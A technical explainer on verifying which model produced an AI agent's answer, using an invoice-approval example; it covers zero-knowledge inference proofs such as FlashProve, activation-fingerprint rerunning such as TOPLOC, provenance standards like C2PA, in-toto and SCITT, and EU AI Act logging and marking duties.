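| Evidence | If the company forges the record | If the router changes the model's name | If the provider runs B-medium-1 as A-large-2 |
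|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or Gemini signature field | The provider might detect it, but outsiders can't | Not designed to detect this | No help |
| Provenance Seal | Detected | Detected | Not detected, but the provider has signed a false name |
| Notarised connection | Detected, if the notary is independent | Detected only with a direct connection to the provider | Not detected |
| Sealed router | Not detected later, because there are no receipts | Prevented | Not detected |
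| Trusted hardware that measures the weights and signs each response | Detected | Detected | Detected, unless the provider has tampered with the hardware |

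## Proving that particular weights produced the answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) lets an auditor check which weights produced an answer without having to trust the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights once, then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

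Computing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference itself, but researchers have been closing the gap over the last two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of talks on the website of the research group FAR.AI. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves answers from a model with 400 billion weights, using 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally.

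### The commitment and the proof

A SHA-256 hash of the weights file would identify A-large-2, but a verifier without the file couldn't use the hash to check an answer. A commitment also identifies the weights, and it lets the provider prove facts about them without revealing them. The provider can't switch to other weights later, because they wouldn't match the commitment.

In designs based on hash functions, the provider first expands the weights into a longer list, so that changing a single weight changes a large share of the entries. It then hashes the list into a tree, like the one for the append-only log. To prove a claim about the weights, it reveals a few randomly chosen entries with their inclusion proofs. A false claim would conflict with so many entries that a small sample is enough to expose it. The provider also mixes random numbers into the list so that the revealed entries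 don't disclose any weights.

For invoice F-2071, the process would go like this:

1. Before taking any requests, the developer of A-large-2 publishes the commitment and the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations that uses the weights.
2. The company sends its request and gets the response in the usual way.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn this request into this response.
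4. The verifier gives the commitment, the request, the response and the proof to a checking program, which accepts or rejects them.

*NanoZK* (2026) describes another such system and names the three properties the proof needs. Completeness means an honest provider's proof passes. Soundness means a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Zero-knowledge means the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

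An outside auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, but needs the conversation, including the text of the invoice. These proofs also usually assume that the model's architecture is public, and the developer of a closed model might prefer to keep it secret.

### Checking arithmetic without repeating it

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. A very small example shows how a verifier can check many multiplications at the cost of one. Suppose the weights W are a table with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the model processes two tokens, which it represents as x₁ = (1, 2) and x₂ = (3, 1). The provider claims that

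W x₁ = (4, 11) and W x₂ = (7, 13)

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and uses them to combine the inputs and the claimed outputs:

5x₁ + 2x₂ = (11, 12)

5 × (4, 11) + 2 × (7, 13) = (34, 81)

If the claims are true, multiplying W by the combined input must give the combined output. Here, W × (11, 12) is (34, 81), so the check passes. If the provider had changed the 13 to 12, the combined output would be (34, 79) and the check would fail. For 1,024 tokens, one multiplication by W would replace 1,024. A false claim almost never passes if the random numbers come from a huge range and the provider has to fix its claims before it learns the numbers.

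The verifier still can't multiply by W, because it doesn't have the weights. Proof systems therefore apply random combinations again, this time to the weights, until only a single value computed from W is left to check. The provider supplies that value and uses the commitment to prove it correct.

Some steps, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, aren't multiplications. NanoZK describes them as hard to translate directly into a proof. One solution is a public table of inputs and outputs. The provider then proves that each of its results appears in the table.

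The provider can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose them to suit a false claim. The verifier then doesn't have to be online to supply them, and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later, as an auditor needs to do.

Proofs also need exact arithmetic. Ordinary GPU software rounds intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the result, and the same weights and input can give slightly different numbers on two runs. Proof systems typically use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The provider has to use the same arithmetic when answering customers, or the proof may be for a slightly different answer.

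### What FlashProve achieved

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with downloadable weights. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, FlashProve used a 4-bit version of the weights that a third party had released. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion weights for each token.

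FlashProve's work depends on that smaller number. It also loads the weights in pieces from the computer's main memory, so one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, is enough. These are the results, as Razzaq (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, covering about 16 million requests |
| What the verifier downloads once | About 6.5 MB |
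| Longest context | 1,024 tokens per request |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second, or 221 to 226 seconds for the batch |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof on a CPU | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |

A batch of 64 was slightly faster, at 123 tokens per second, but according to the project's guide, that size is unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

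The speed of 111 tokens per second apparently includes the tokens of both the request and the answer. A batch of 24 contexts of 1,024 tokens has 24,576 tokens, and dividing by 111.23 gives 221 seconds, which matches the measured time. A longer request would then leave fewer output tokens for a proof to cover. If the company's instructions, the invoice and the purchase order take up 900 tokens, 124 remain for the answer. That is plenty for a call to `approve_invoice`, but not if the model reasons at length first.

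The overhead of 70 to 95 times comes from a slightly uneven comparison. The ordinary run used 8-bit weights on eight H100s, while the proofs used 4-bit weights on one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as ordinary inference across the runs, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested.

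An auditor also has to trust the checking program. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's three properties in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. A fast C++ verifier and a slow Lean reference verifier agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

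The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. This matters more to the provider than to the company, because a fault in the program could leak the weights. A sound verifier still protects the company by rejecting false proofs, however the provider made them.

Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifiable inference for production APIs, appeared in the same month, so the limits may not last long.

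### Proving the choice of tokens

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step, called sampling, picks one. The proof has to cover both steps. Suppose the provider generates the response with B-medium-1 and then runs A-large-2 over the finished text. A proof of only A-large-2's calculations would pass, because those calculations are genuine, even though B-medium-1 generated the text.

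The simplest remedy is to turn off the randomness, so that the model always takes the most likely token. The proof then has to show that each token in the response had the highest probability. If the company wants randomness, the provider should derive the random numbers from a nonce that the company supplies. Otherwise the provider could try thousands of random numbers until A-large-2 produced the answer the provider wanted, and then prove that the model produced it.

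An accounts agent doesn't need varied answers, so it can run without randomness. A valid proof would then show that A-large-2 gives this exact answer to this exact request, so it wouldn't matter if B-medium-1 had written the same words first.

The same reasoning helps detect hidden system prompts. The proof covers a specific sequence of input tokens, and the verifier can build that sequence from the company's request. If the provider had added its own instructions, the sequences would differ and the check would fail unless the provider disclosed them.

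### Earlier proofs and competing ones

Constantin reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That is about 51 seconds per token, so FlashProve is roughly 5,700 times faster when it proves 24 requests together and 900 times faster when it proves one. The article doesn't say what hardware the earlier proof used, so part of the speedup may come from hardware rather than method.

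The 2024 system zkLLM can produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof is about 200 kilobytes, according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026). FlashProve's proofs are over 90 times larger. But zkLLM's short proofs depend on a type of cryptography that a large quantum computer could break, while Anthropic says FlashProve's hash-based design would resist one. This could matter to an auditor who has to rely on a proof many years later.

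Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, and its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's. On models that use all their weights for every token, Sable takes about as long per active weight as FlashProve does on Maverick, but on a mixture of experts it takes 6 to 11 times as long.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable announced a system in August with a 16,000-token window, which exceeds the 1,024-token limit. Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results.

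Proofs can also cover an agent's whole run instead of one turn. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds. Proving time depends heavily on model size and transcript length, so the 99.74 seconds isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's 59 seconds for one full-length request on Maverick. For the invoice rule, a proof of the whole run would be more useful than a proof of the last turn, because it could include the turns in which another model summarised the documents.

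### Having someone else rerun the model

It takes less computation for another party to run the model again and compare its internal values with the provider's. These values, called activations, are the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a compact fingerprint of some activations while generating the response. A checker with its own copy of the model then runs it on the request and response and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

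TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar inputs. With an ordinary hash, small rounding differences between two honest runs would produce unrelated fingerprints. TOPLOC relies on the largest activations, which vary little between honest runs. The checker accepts small differences between fingerprints and rejects large ones.

In its own tests, TOPLOC detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different types of GPU. It did much better than the behavioural tests, which were poor at detecting quantized copies. But the true error rates are probably not zero. As a rule of thumb, no errors in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

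Having B-medium-1 write the text and A-large-2 read it would also produce a genuine fingerprint, because A really did process the text. The checker should therefore also look at how likely A was to choose each token, which it can calculate during the same run. That would expose many substitutions in long answers but few in short tool calls.

Rerunning is cheap because the model can read a finished text much faster than it can write one. The checker doesn't need to rerun everything, either. The provider hands over its fingerprints before it knows which answers the checker will pick, so it can't limit its cheating to the others. Suppose a provider substitutes 10 of 1,000 approvals, a rate that a behavioural test could easily miss. If the checker reruns a random 5% of the approvals, the chance of picking at least one of the ten is

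1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With 20% of the approvals, the chance rises to 89%. A mismatch would also identify the particular approval that came from the wrong model.

The main drawback is that the checker needs the weights. If the weights are downloadable, the finance team or its auditor can do the check, given enough GPUs. If the model is closed, only the developer or an organisation it trusts with the weights, such as a cloud host or an evaluator under contract, can do it. When the developer is the suspect, a check it runs itself is still a self-report.

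| | Zero-knowledge proof | Rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra work | 70 to 95 times normal inference, with FlashProve | Saving a small fingerprint |
| What the checker needs | The conversation, the commitment, the proof and a CPU | The conversation, the fingerprint, the weights and enough GPUs to run them |
| Who can check a closed model | Anyone with the conversation | The developer and those it trusts |
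| Chance of error | Negligible, if the protocol and code are correct | None observed in TOPLOC's tests |
| Works with ordinary rounding | No | Yes |

### The cost for 200 turns a day

Suppose the accounts agent makes 200 model turns a day, and 20 of them call `approve_invoice`. To stay within FlashProve's limits, assume that the agent runs on Maverick and that every turn fills the 1,024-token context. Also assume that a GPU costs 3 euros an hour.

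| | All 200 turns | Only the 20 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to prove | 204,800 | 20,480 |
| GPU time at 111 tokens per second | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |
| GPU cost | €1.53 | €0.15 |
| Size of the proofs | 3.8 GB | 376 MB |
| Checking time on one CPU thread | 70 minutes | 7 minutes |

The proofs are expensive only compared with ordinary inference, which would take about 26 seconds of GPU time for all 200 turns. Even proving every turn would cost little next to the 20 euros of staff time for one wrongly refused invoice. Storage is a bigger nuisance. Over 250 working days, proofs for every turn would take up about 940 gigabytes, while proofs for the approvals alone would take up 94. The turn record needs only the hash of the proof and the commitment, which together add 64 bytes if the record also stores the commitment as a hash.

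The low GPU times assume full batches. If the verifier wants a proof before each payment, the provider has to prove each approval separately. That takes about 59 seconds, plus 17 seconds for checking, which fits within the verifier's five-minute limit. Proving the 20 approvals this way would take about 20 minutes of GPU time a day. Proving them together in the evening would take 3 or 4 minutes, but the company wouldn't find out about a wrong model until after the payments had been made.

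Context length is a much stricter limit than cost. Many agents' instructions and tool descriptions exceed 1,024 tokens before the agent receives an invoice. If each turn used 10,000 tokens and a later version of FlashProve kept the same speed per token, 200 turns would take about five hours of GPU time. The actual time would probably be longer, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the length of the text.

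For now, the harness could start a new, short conversation for each approval, with brief instructions, one tool, the invoice and the purchase order. A one-page invoice might fit, but a 40-page one would need a summary from another model, and the proof wouldn't show that the summary was complete.

### From a commitment to a model name

A valid proof shows that the weights behind a certain commitment, say 7c1e…, produced the approval, but not that those weights are A-large-2. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes how a provider can exploit this gap by choosing trivial weights that fit the public architecture of a large model but need far less computation. Publishing the commitment in advance stops the provider from changing weights between requests, but not from committing to the wrong weights.

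The developer can close part of the gap by signing a statement that 7c1e… is the commitment for A-large-2. If the weights are public, outsiders can also download them and recompute the commitment, provided they have the exact file and any random numbers that went into the commitment. A commitment to the 4-bit version of Maverick wouldn't match a commitment to Meta's original weights, although most people would call both Llama 4 Maverick.

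The finance team could avoid relying on the name. When it tests a model on a few hundred old invoices, it can ask for proofs of some of the answers and note the commitment. It would have to choose those answers at random and only after receiving the answers, or the provider could use different weights for the rest. If the proof for F-2071 uses the same commitment, the model that approved the invoice is the one the team tested. Constantin mentions a similar use for independent evaluators, who could confirm that the model they test is the one the provider serves to the public.

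Rules about suppliers and families need more than proof of which weights produced the answer. Training A-large-2 a little further on the company's own data would change its weights and give it an unrelated commitment, so two commitments don't show whether one model descends from the other. The family list would need a column for commitments, and its maintainer would still have to rely on the developer, or on other evidence of how the model was trained, to assign each commitment to a family.

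## Fitting model attestations into provenance standards

The company's turn records use a custom format, so an outside auditor needs special software to read them. The company could instead use one of several existing standards for recording where files, programs and other digital objects came from. For invoice F-2071, the important differences between these standards are what object each standard describes, who signs, and whether it can identify the model behind a single tool call.

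| Standard | What it describes | Who signs | Can it identify the model behind a tool call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA content credentials | The history of a media file or document | The software or device that made or edited the file | It has an optional model field, but its purpose is to describe published files |
| SLSA | How someone built a piece of software | The build service, from level 2 upwards | No |
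| in-toto | Any object with a hash, though its purpose is to describe software | Whoever makes the statement | Yes, with custom fields |
| OpenSSF model signing | Weight files in storage | Usually the model's developer | No |
| RATS | The state of a computer and its software | The computer's hardware | Only if the evidence covers the weights and the response |
| SCITT | Any signed statement that someone enters in a log | The statement's author, plus the log for its receipt | Only if the statement does |

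### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a specification for content credentials, which are signed records that accompany pictures, videos, sound recordings or documents. Each record lists who or what made the file and how it has changed, and includes a hash of the content.

Trust in a credential depends on the signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a list of approved authorities that issue certificates to signing software and devices. A reader can check that the signer's certificate came from one of them and that nobody has altered the file or its record. C2PA stresses that these checks don't establish whether the recorded history is true.

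C2PA's explanatory paper *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (July 2026) describes two places for information about the model in version 2.4 of the specification. One is the `softwareAgent` field, which names the AI tool or system, for example "Fabrikam Text2Image", version 3.5. This product name might stay the same when the vendor changes the underlying model.

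The other place is an optional AI disclosure, which has fields for the model's type, name and identifier. Only the type is compulsory, so a disclosure can be valid without naming the model. Google's *ai_disclosure_assertion.proto* (2026), a software schema for the same format, has the same requirement. In one of C2PA's examples, the type is just "diffusion", a broad class of image generators.

Suppose the accounts agent writes a monthly payments report as a PDF. The report's content credential could name A-large-2, mark the paragraphs the model wrote, include the prompt, and show whether a person later edited the text. But the software making the credential may have copied "A-large-2" from its settings, and C2PA allows a signer to include information it gathered from elsewhere.

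In principle, C2PA could also cover the tool call that approved the invoice. Its definition of a file includes data that software generates on the fly, and a credential can be stored separately from the data it describes. The documentation for a C2PA software library, Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, lists a source type for model-generated data such as CSV files.

Model attestations still fit poorly into provenance standards, because a content credential describes a published output, while a tool call is a short-lived message that may trigger a payment. A credential should stay valid indefinitely so that someone can check a photograph years later, but an approval should work only once, within five minutes. Credentials are also optional under C2PA, and the lack of one isn't meant to make readers distrust a file, whereas the company's verifier has to refuse any approval that lacks a record.

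The two also differ in how often they need signatures. C2PA recommends creating credentials as rarely as possible, at events such as creating or exporting a file, because signing takes effort and may involve online services, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls a day. The company could add its own fields for sessions and one-time use, but ordinary C2PA software wouldn't enforce them.

A watermark serves a different purpose from a model attestation. It is a hidden pattern that helps people recognise AI-generated content or find its missing credential. An invoice number and an amount also leave almost no room for one.

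### The turn record as an in-toto statement

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of security for producing software, with separate tracks for building programs and for managing their source code. The current version is 1.2, which Encryption Consulting dates to November 2025. SignPath's *SLSA attestations* explains that at level 2 of the build track, a hosted service generates and signs the record of how it built the program. At level 3, each build also runs in a fresh, isolated environment. Developers can't easily forge a record that the build service signs, for the same reason that the agent can't forge one signed with proxy-key-3.

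SLSA covers how software is built, so it can't identify the model that approved an invoice. It can make the proxy more trustworthy, though. If the auditor has reviewed the proxy's source code, a SLSA record can link that code to the finished program, and a hardware measurement can show that the company is running that program.

A more flexible format comes from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how people produce software. SLSA's build records are one type of in-toto statement. Xygeni's *Attestation format* describes three layers:

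- The envelope holds the signature.
- The statement identifies the object by its hash.
- The predicate holds the details.

Here is the turn record for the 4,800-euro invoice in this format, without its envelope and with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "approve_invoice",
    "digest": { "sha256": "c07a…" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://company.example/model-turn/v1",
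  "predicate": {
    "session": "accounts-0312-17",
    "turn": 1,
    "attempt": 1,
    "nonce": "Zk3v…",
    "endpoint": "https://router.example/v1/messages",
    "requested_model": "A-large-2",
    "reported_models": ["A-small-2"],
    "request_hash": "5e0c…",
    "response_hash": "b91f…",
    "complete": true,
    "received_at": "2026-03-12T14:07:31Z"
  }
}
```

The subject is the tool call. The proxy extracts it from the response and hashes it in canonical form, including its identifier, name and arguments. The verifier can then hash the call it receives and look for a match without needing the whole response. This is simpler than the original turn record, but it relies on the proxy to extract the call correctly. If a response approves two invoices, the statement needs two subjects.

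Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects only by their hashes. The name "approve_invoice" is therefore just a label, and the verifier should read the tool's name from the call itself. The signature and key identifier move to the envelope, and the record's version number becomes the "v1" at the end of the predicate type.

Most of the other fields mean something only to people who know the company's format.

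| Field | Meaning outside the company |
|---|---|
| `_type`, `subject`, `digest`, `predicateType` | in-toto defines these |
| `requested_model`, `reported_models` | None in in-toto, though OpenTelemetry's log format, still in development, has similar fields |
| `request_hash`, `response_hash` | SHA-256 is standard, but the format doesn't settle whether it covers the original bytes or canonical JSON |
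| `received_at` | The way of writing the time is standard, but the time could be that of the first byte or the last |
| `session`, `turn`, `attempt`, `nonce`, `endpoint`, `complete` | None |

An auditor's ordinary in-toto software could check the signature and find the call, but it wouldn't compare `reported_models` with the family A list. The company would have to give the auditor a description of the fields and a program that applies the policy.

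It could also propose its predicate to in-toto's maintainers, who review formats for common uses. They might reject it because the specification describes every subject as a software artifact, and a payment instruction isn't one.

AI-written code fits the framework better. *Predicate Specification* describes a custom in-toto predicate for each commit an agent makes. The predicate has fields for the tool, the model, the agent's instructions and any human approver. A signed predicate is better than a "Co-authored-by" line because the signature exposes later edits. But if the agent's own software fills in the model field, the model name is still self-reported.

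### Weight files, hardware evidence and log receipts

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a project for signing models. The developer hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes, so anyone who downloads A-large-2 can check that the files are complete and unaltered. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, notes that the signature covers files at rest, not the model's outputs. A company that hosts the model could check the signature and still load B-medium-1 later.

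The signed hashes could also serve as the developer's reference when trusted hardware measures the weights, as long as the program that loads them hashes the files the same way.

Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) is a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its architecture, RFC 9334, appeared in 2023 and gives a name to each role in checking a distant computer. If a provider ran A-large-2 in trusted hardware, the roles would be:

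- **Attester:** the provider's server, which produces evidence about its own state.
- **Endorser:** the chip manufacturer, which vouches for the hardware's signing key.
- **Reference value provider:** the developer of A-large-2, which publishes the expected hash.
- **Verifier:** the program that compares the evidence with the expected values and issues a result.
- **Relying party:** the program that uses the result to permit or refuse the approval.

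The company's verifier would do the last two jobs. RATS separates them because one specialist service can check the evidence for many customers.

In RATS, evidence concerns the attester itself. The proxy could therefore produce evidence about the program it runs, but the model name in its turn record comes from another party. Calling that record "RATS evidence" would overstate its strength. RFC 9334 is an informational document that explains the roles and how to keep evidence fresh, but it has no standard field for a model's identity.

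Another IETF group develops Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), in which an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the issuer and the statement against its registration rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt proves that the statement is in the log, so the auditor can verify this later without contacting the service.

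SCITT accepts statements about almost anything, so the company could put its in-toto statement inside a SCITT one. An independent SCITT service, like an outside witness for the proxy's log, would stop staff from changing old records but not from entering false ones. The service would also hold the readable parts of each statement, including the names of the company's models and router.

### Proposals that combine a model name with a tool call

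Some newer proposals do describe tool calls. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi et al., 2026) describes a system that turns each MCP tool request into a small document called a manifest. A program checks the manifest against a policy, signs it, and verifies the signature before the tool runs. In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of the manifests that were expired, malformed, reused or against policy.

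Jamshidi and colleagues' example manifest includes the model's name, "GPT 5.3", along with the tool and its permitted scope. But this field records only which model was requested, and they exclude attacks in which the model service is compromised.

Three other proposals are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A draft becomes an IETF standard only after review and formal approval, and none of these three has become a standard.

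*AFiR SPICE Profile* (June 2026) comes closest to what the invoice rule requires. A single signature covers hashes of the input and output, the model's identifier, the tool's name and the session. Signing takes under a millisecond and requires no special hardware. However, the agent signs with its own key, so the record is a self-report, though one well protected against later changes.

In *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN*, an individual draft whose March version expired on September 19, Krishnan (2026) asks for stronger evidence. The draft's sample policies include requiring trusted hardware for financial operations and blocking particular model versions. *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN* would keep hardware quotes or zero-knowledge proofs in an ordered log and put only the log's root in the agent's access token. This keeps the token small, but the company still needs a provider that can supply the quotes or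 proofs.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations*, another individual draft, defines a record of a whole session. The record has separate entries for messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning, and describes the agent separately from the program recording it. It would suit an auditor who needs to find out whether another model made the decision in an earlier turn.

### The draft on a model's whole lifecycle

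Sharif's draft tries to connect everything from training data to the final answer in one chain of signed records. For A-large-2, the chain would work like this:

1. The developer hashes every training document, combines the hashes into a tree and signs the root.
2. It hashes the weights and signs the result together with the hash of the training record.
3. If someone quantizes the model, they sign a record with the hashes before and after, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.
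4. When a provider deploys the model, it signs a record linking the hash of the weights to a new public key. The record can include a hardware quote.
5. For each response, the serving program uses the matching private key to sign hashes of the request and response, the model's name and version, the hash of the weights, the time and a nonce.

An auditor would start with the response to the invoice request and follow the hashes back to the training data, checking each signature on the way.

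The fifth record would help with invoice F-2071, because one signature covers both the model's name and the whole output, including the tool call. The third record would help whoever maintains the family list, because it would connect a quantized copy of A-large-2 to the original. The chain has no similar record for fine-tuning, so nothing would connect "A-large-2-finance" to its parent.

The chain has a serious weakness where it matters most for the invoice. As with the Provenance Seal, the signatures would still be valid if the provider lied about the model. Sharif names silent substitution as a threat, but only the hardware quote in the deployment record could expose it, and none of the draft's verification steps checks that quote.

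Several smaller problems would get in a developer's way:

- The serving program signs a JSON object, but the draft sets no canonical form for it, so two correct programs could disagree about the signature.
- The signed object contains the model's version and a deployment identifier, but the response headers contain neither. The verifier has to rebuild the object exactly, so it would need to get both from somewhere else.
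- There is room for only one model name, so the record can't describe a response that started with one model and finished with another.
- Providers remove old keys from their public list after a recommended 30 days. An auditor checking a March approval in July would need a copy that the proxy had saved, or help from the provider.
- A router can delete the signature headers, and the draft has no equivalent of the Provenance Seal's public promise to sign every response.

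A later version could fix most of these problems. Version 00, described here, is an individual Internet-Draft dated March 31, 2026, and expired on October 2. Its cover page lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. The company could sensibly copy the idea of linking a signing key to a hash of the weights, but shouldn't expect other companies' software to be able to read the format.

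### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for keeping logs and for marking AI-generated content. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed some of the deadlines. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duty | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Marking content, Article 50(2) | Systems placed on the market on or after August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
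| Marking content, Article 50(2) | Systems placed on the market earlier | December 2, 2026 |
| Logging, Article 12 | Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| Logging, Article 12 | High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The marking dates come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and the later dates for high-risk systems come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By those dates, the marking duty now covers both older and new systems, but the logging duty won't apply for at least another year.

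Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those contents include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result, but not the model's name.

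A provider may still need to log the model to meet the article's general aims. Replacing a model from family A with one from family B could be a substantial modification, and a log without model names might not show the change. But the Act doesn't require a signature or any other proof that the name is correct. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

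The accounts agent probably falls outside the logging duty. Cuatrecasas lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields for stand-alone high-risk systems, and approving suppliers' invoices isn't obviously part of any of them. An agent that screened job applicants would fall under employment.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. The article does not require the mark to name the model, so a content credential with no model name could still serve the purpose.

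Article 50 requires a mark on AI-generated output, but the mark doesn't need to identify the model. Sharif's draft overstates this requirement by listing the article under "AI system identification" and suggesting that signatures naming the model would help to meet it. A signed record in the company's archive wouldn't mark the output.
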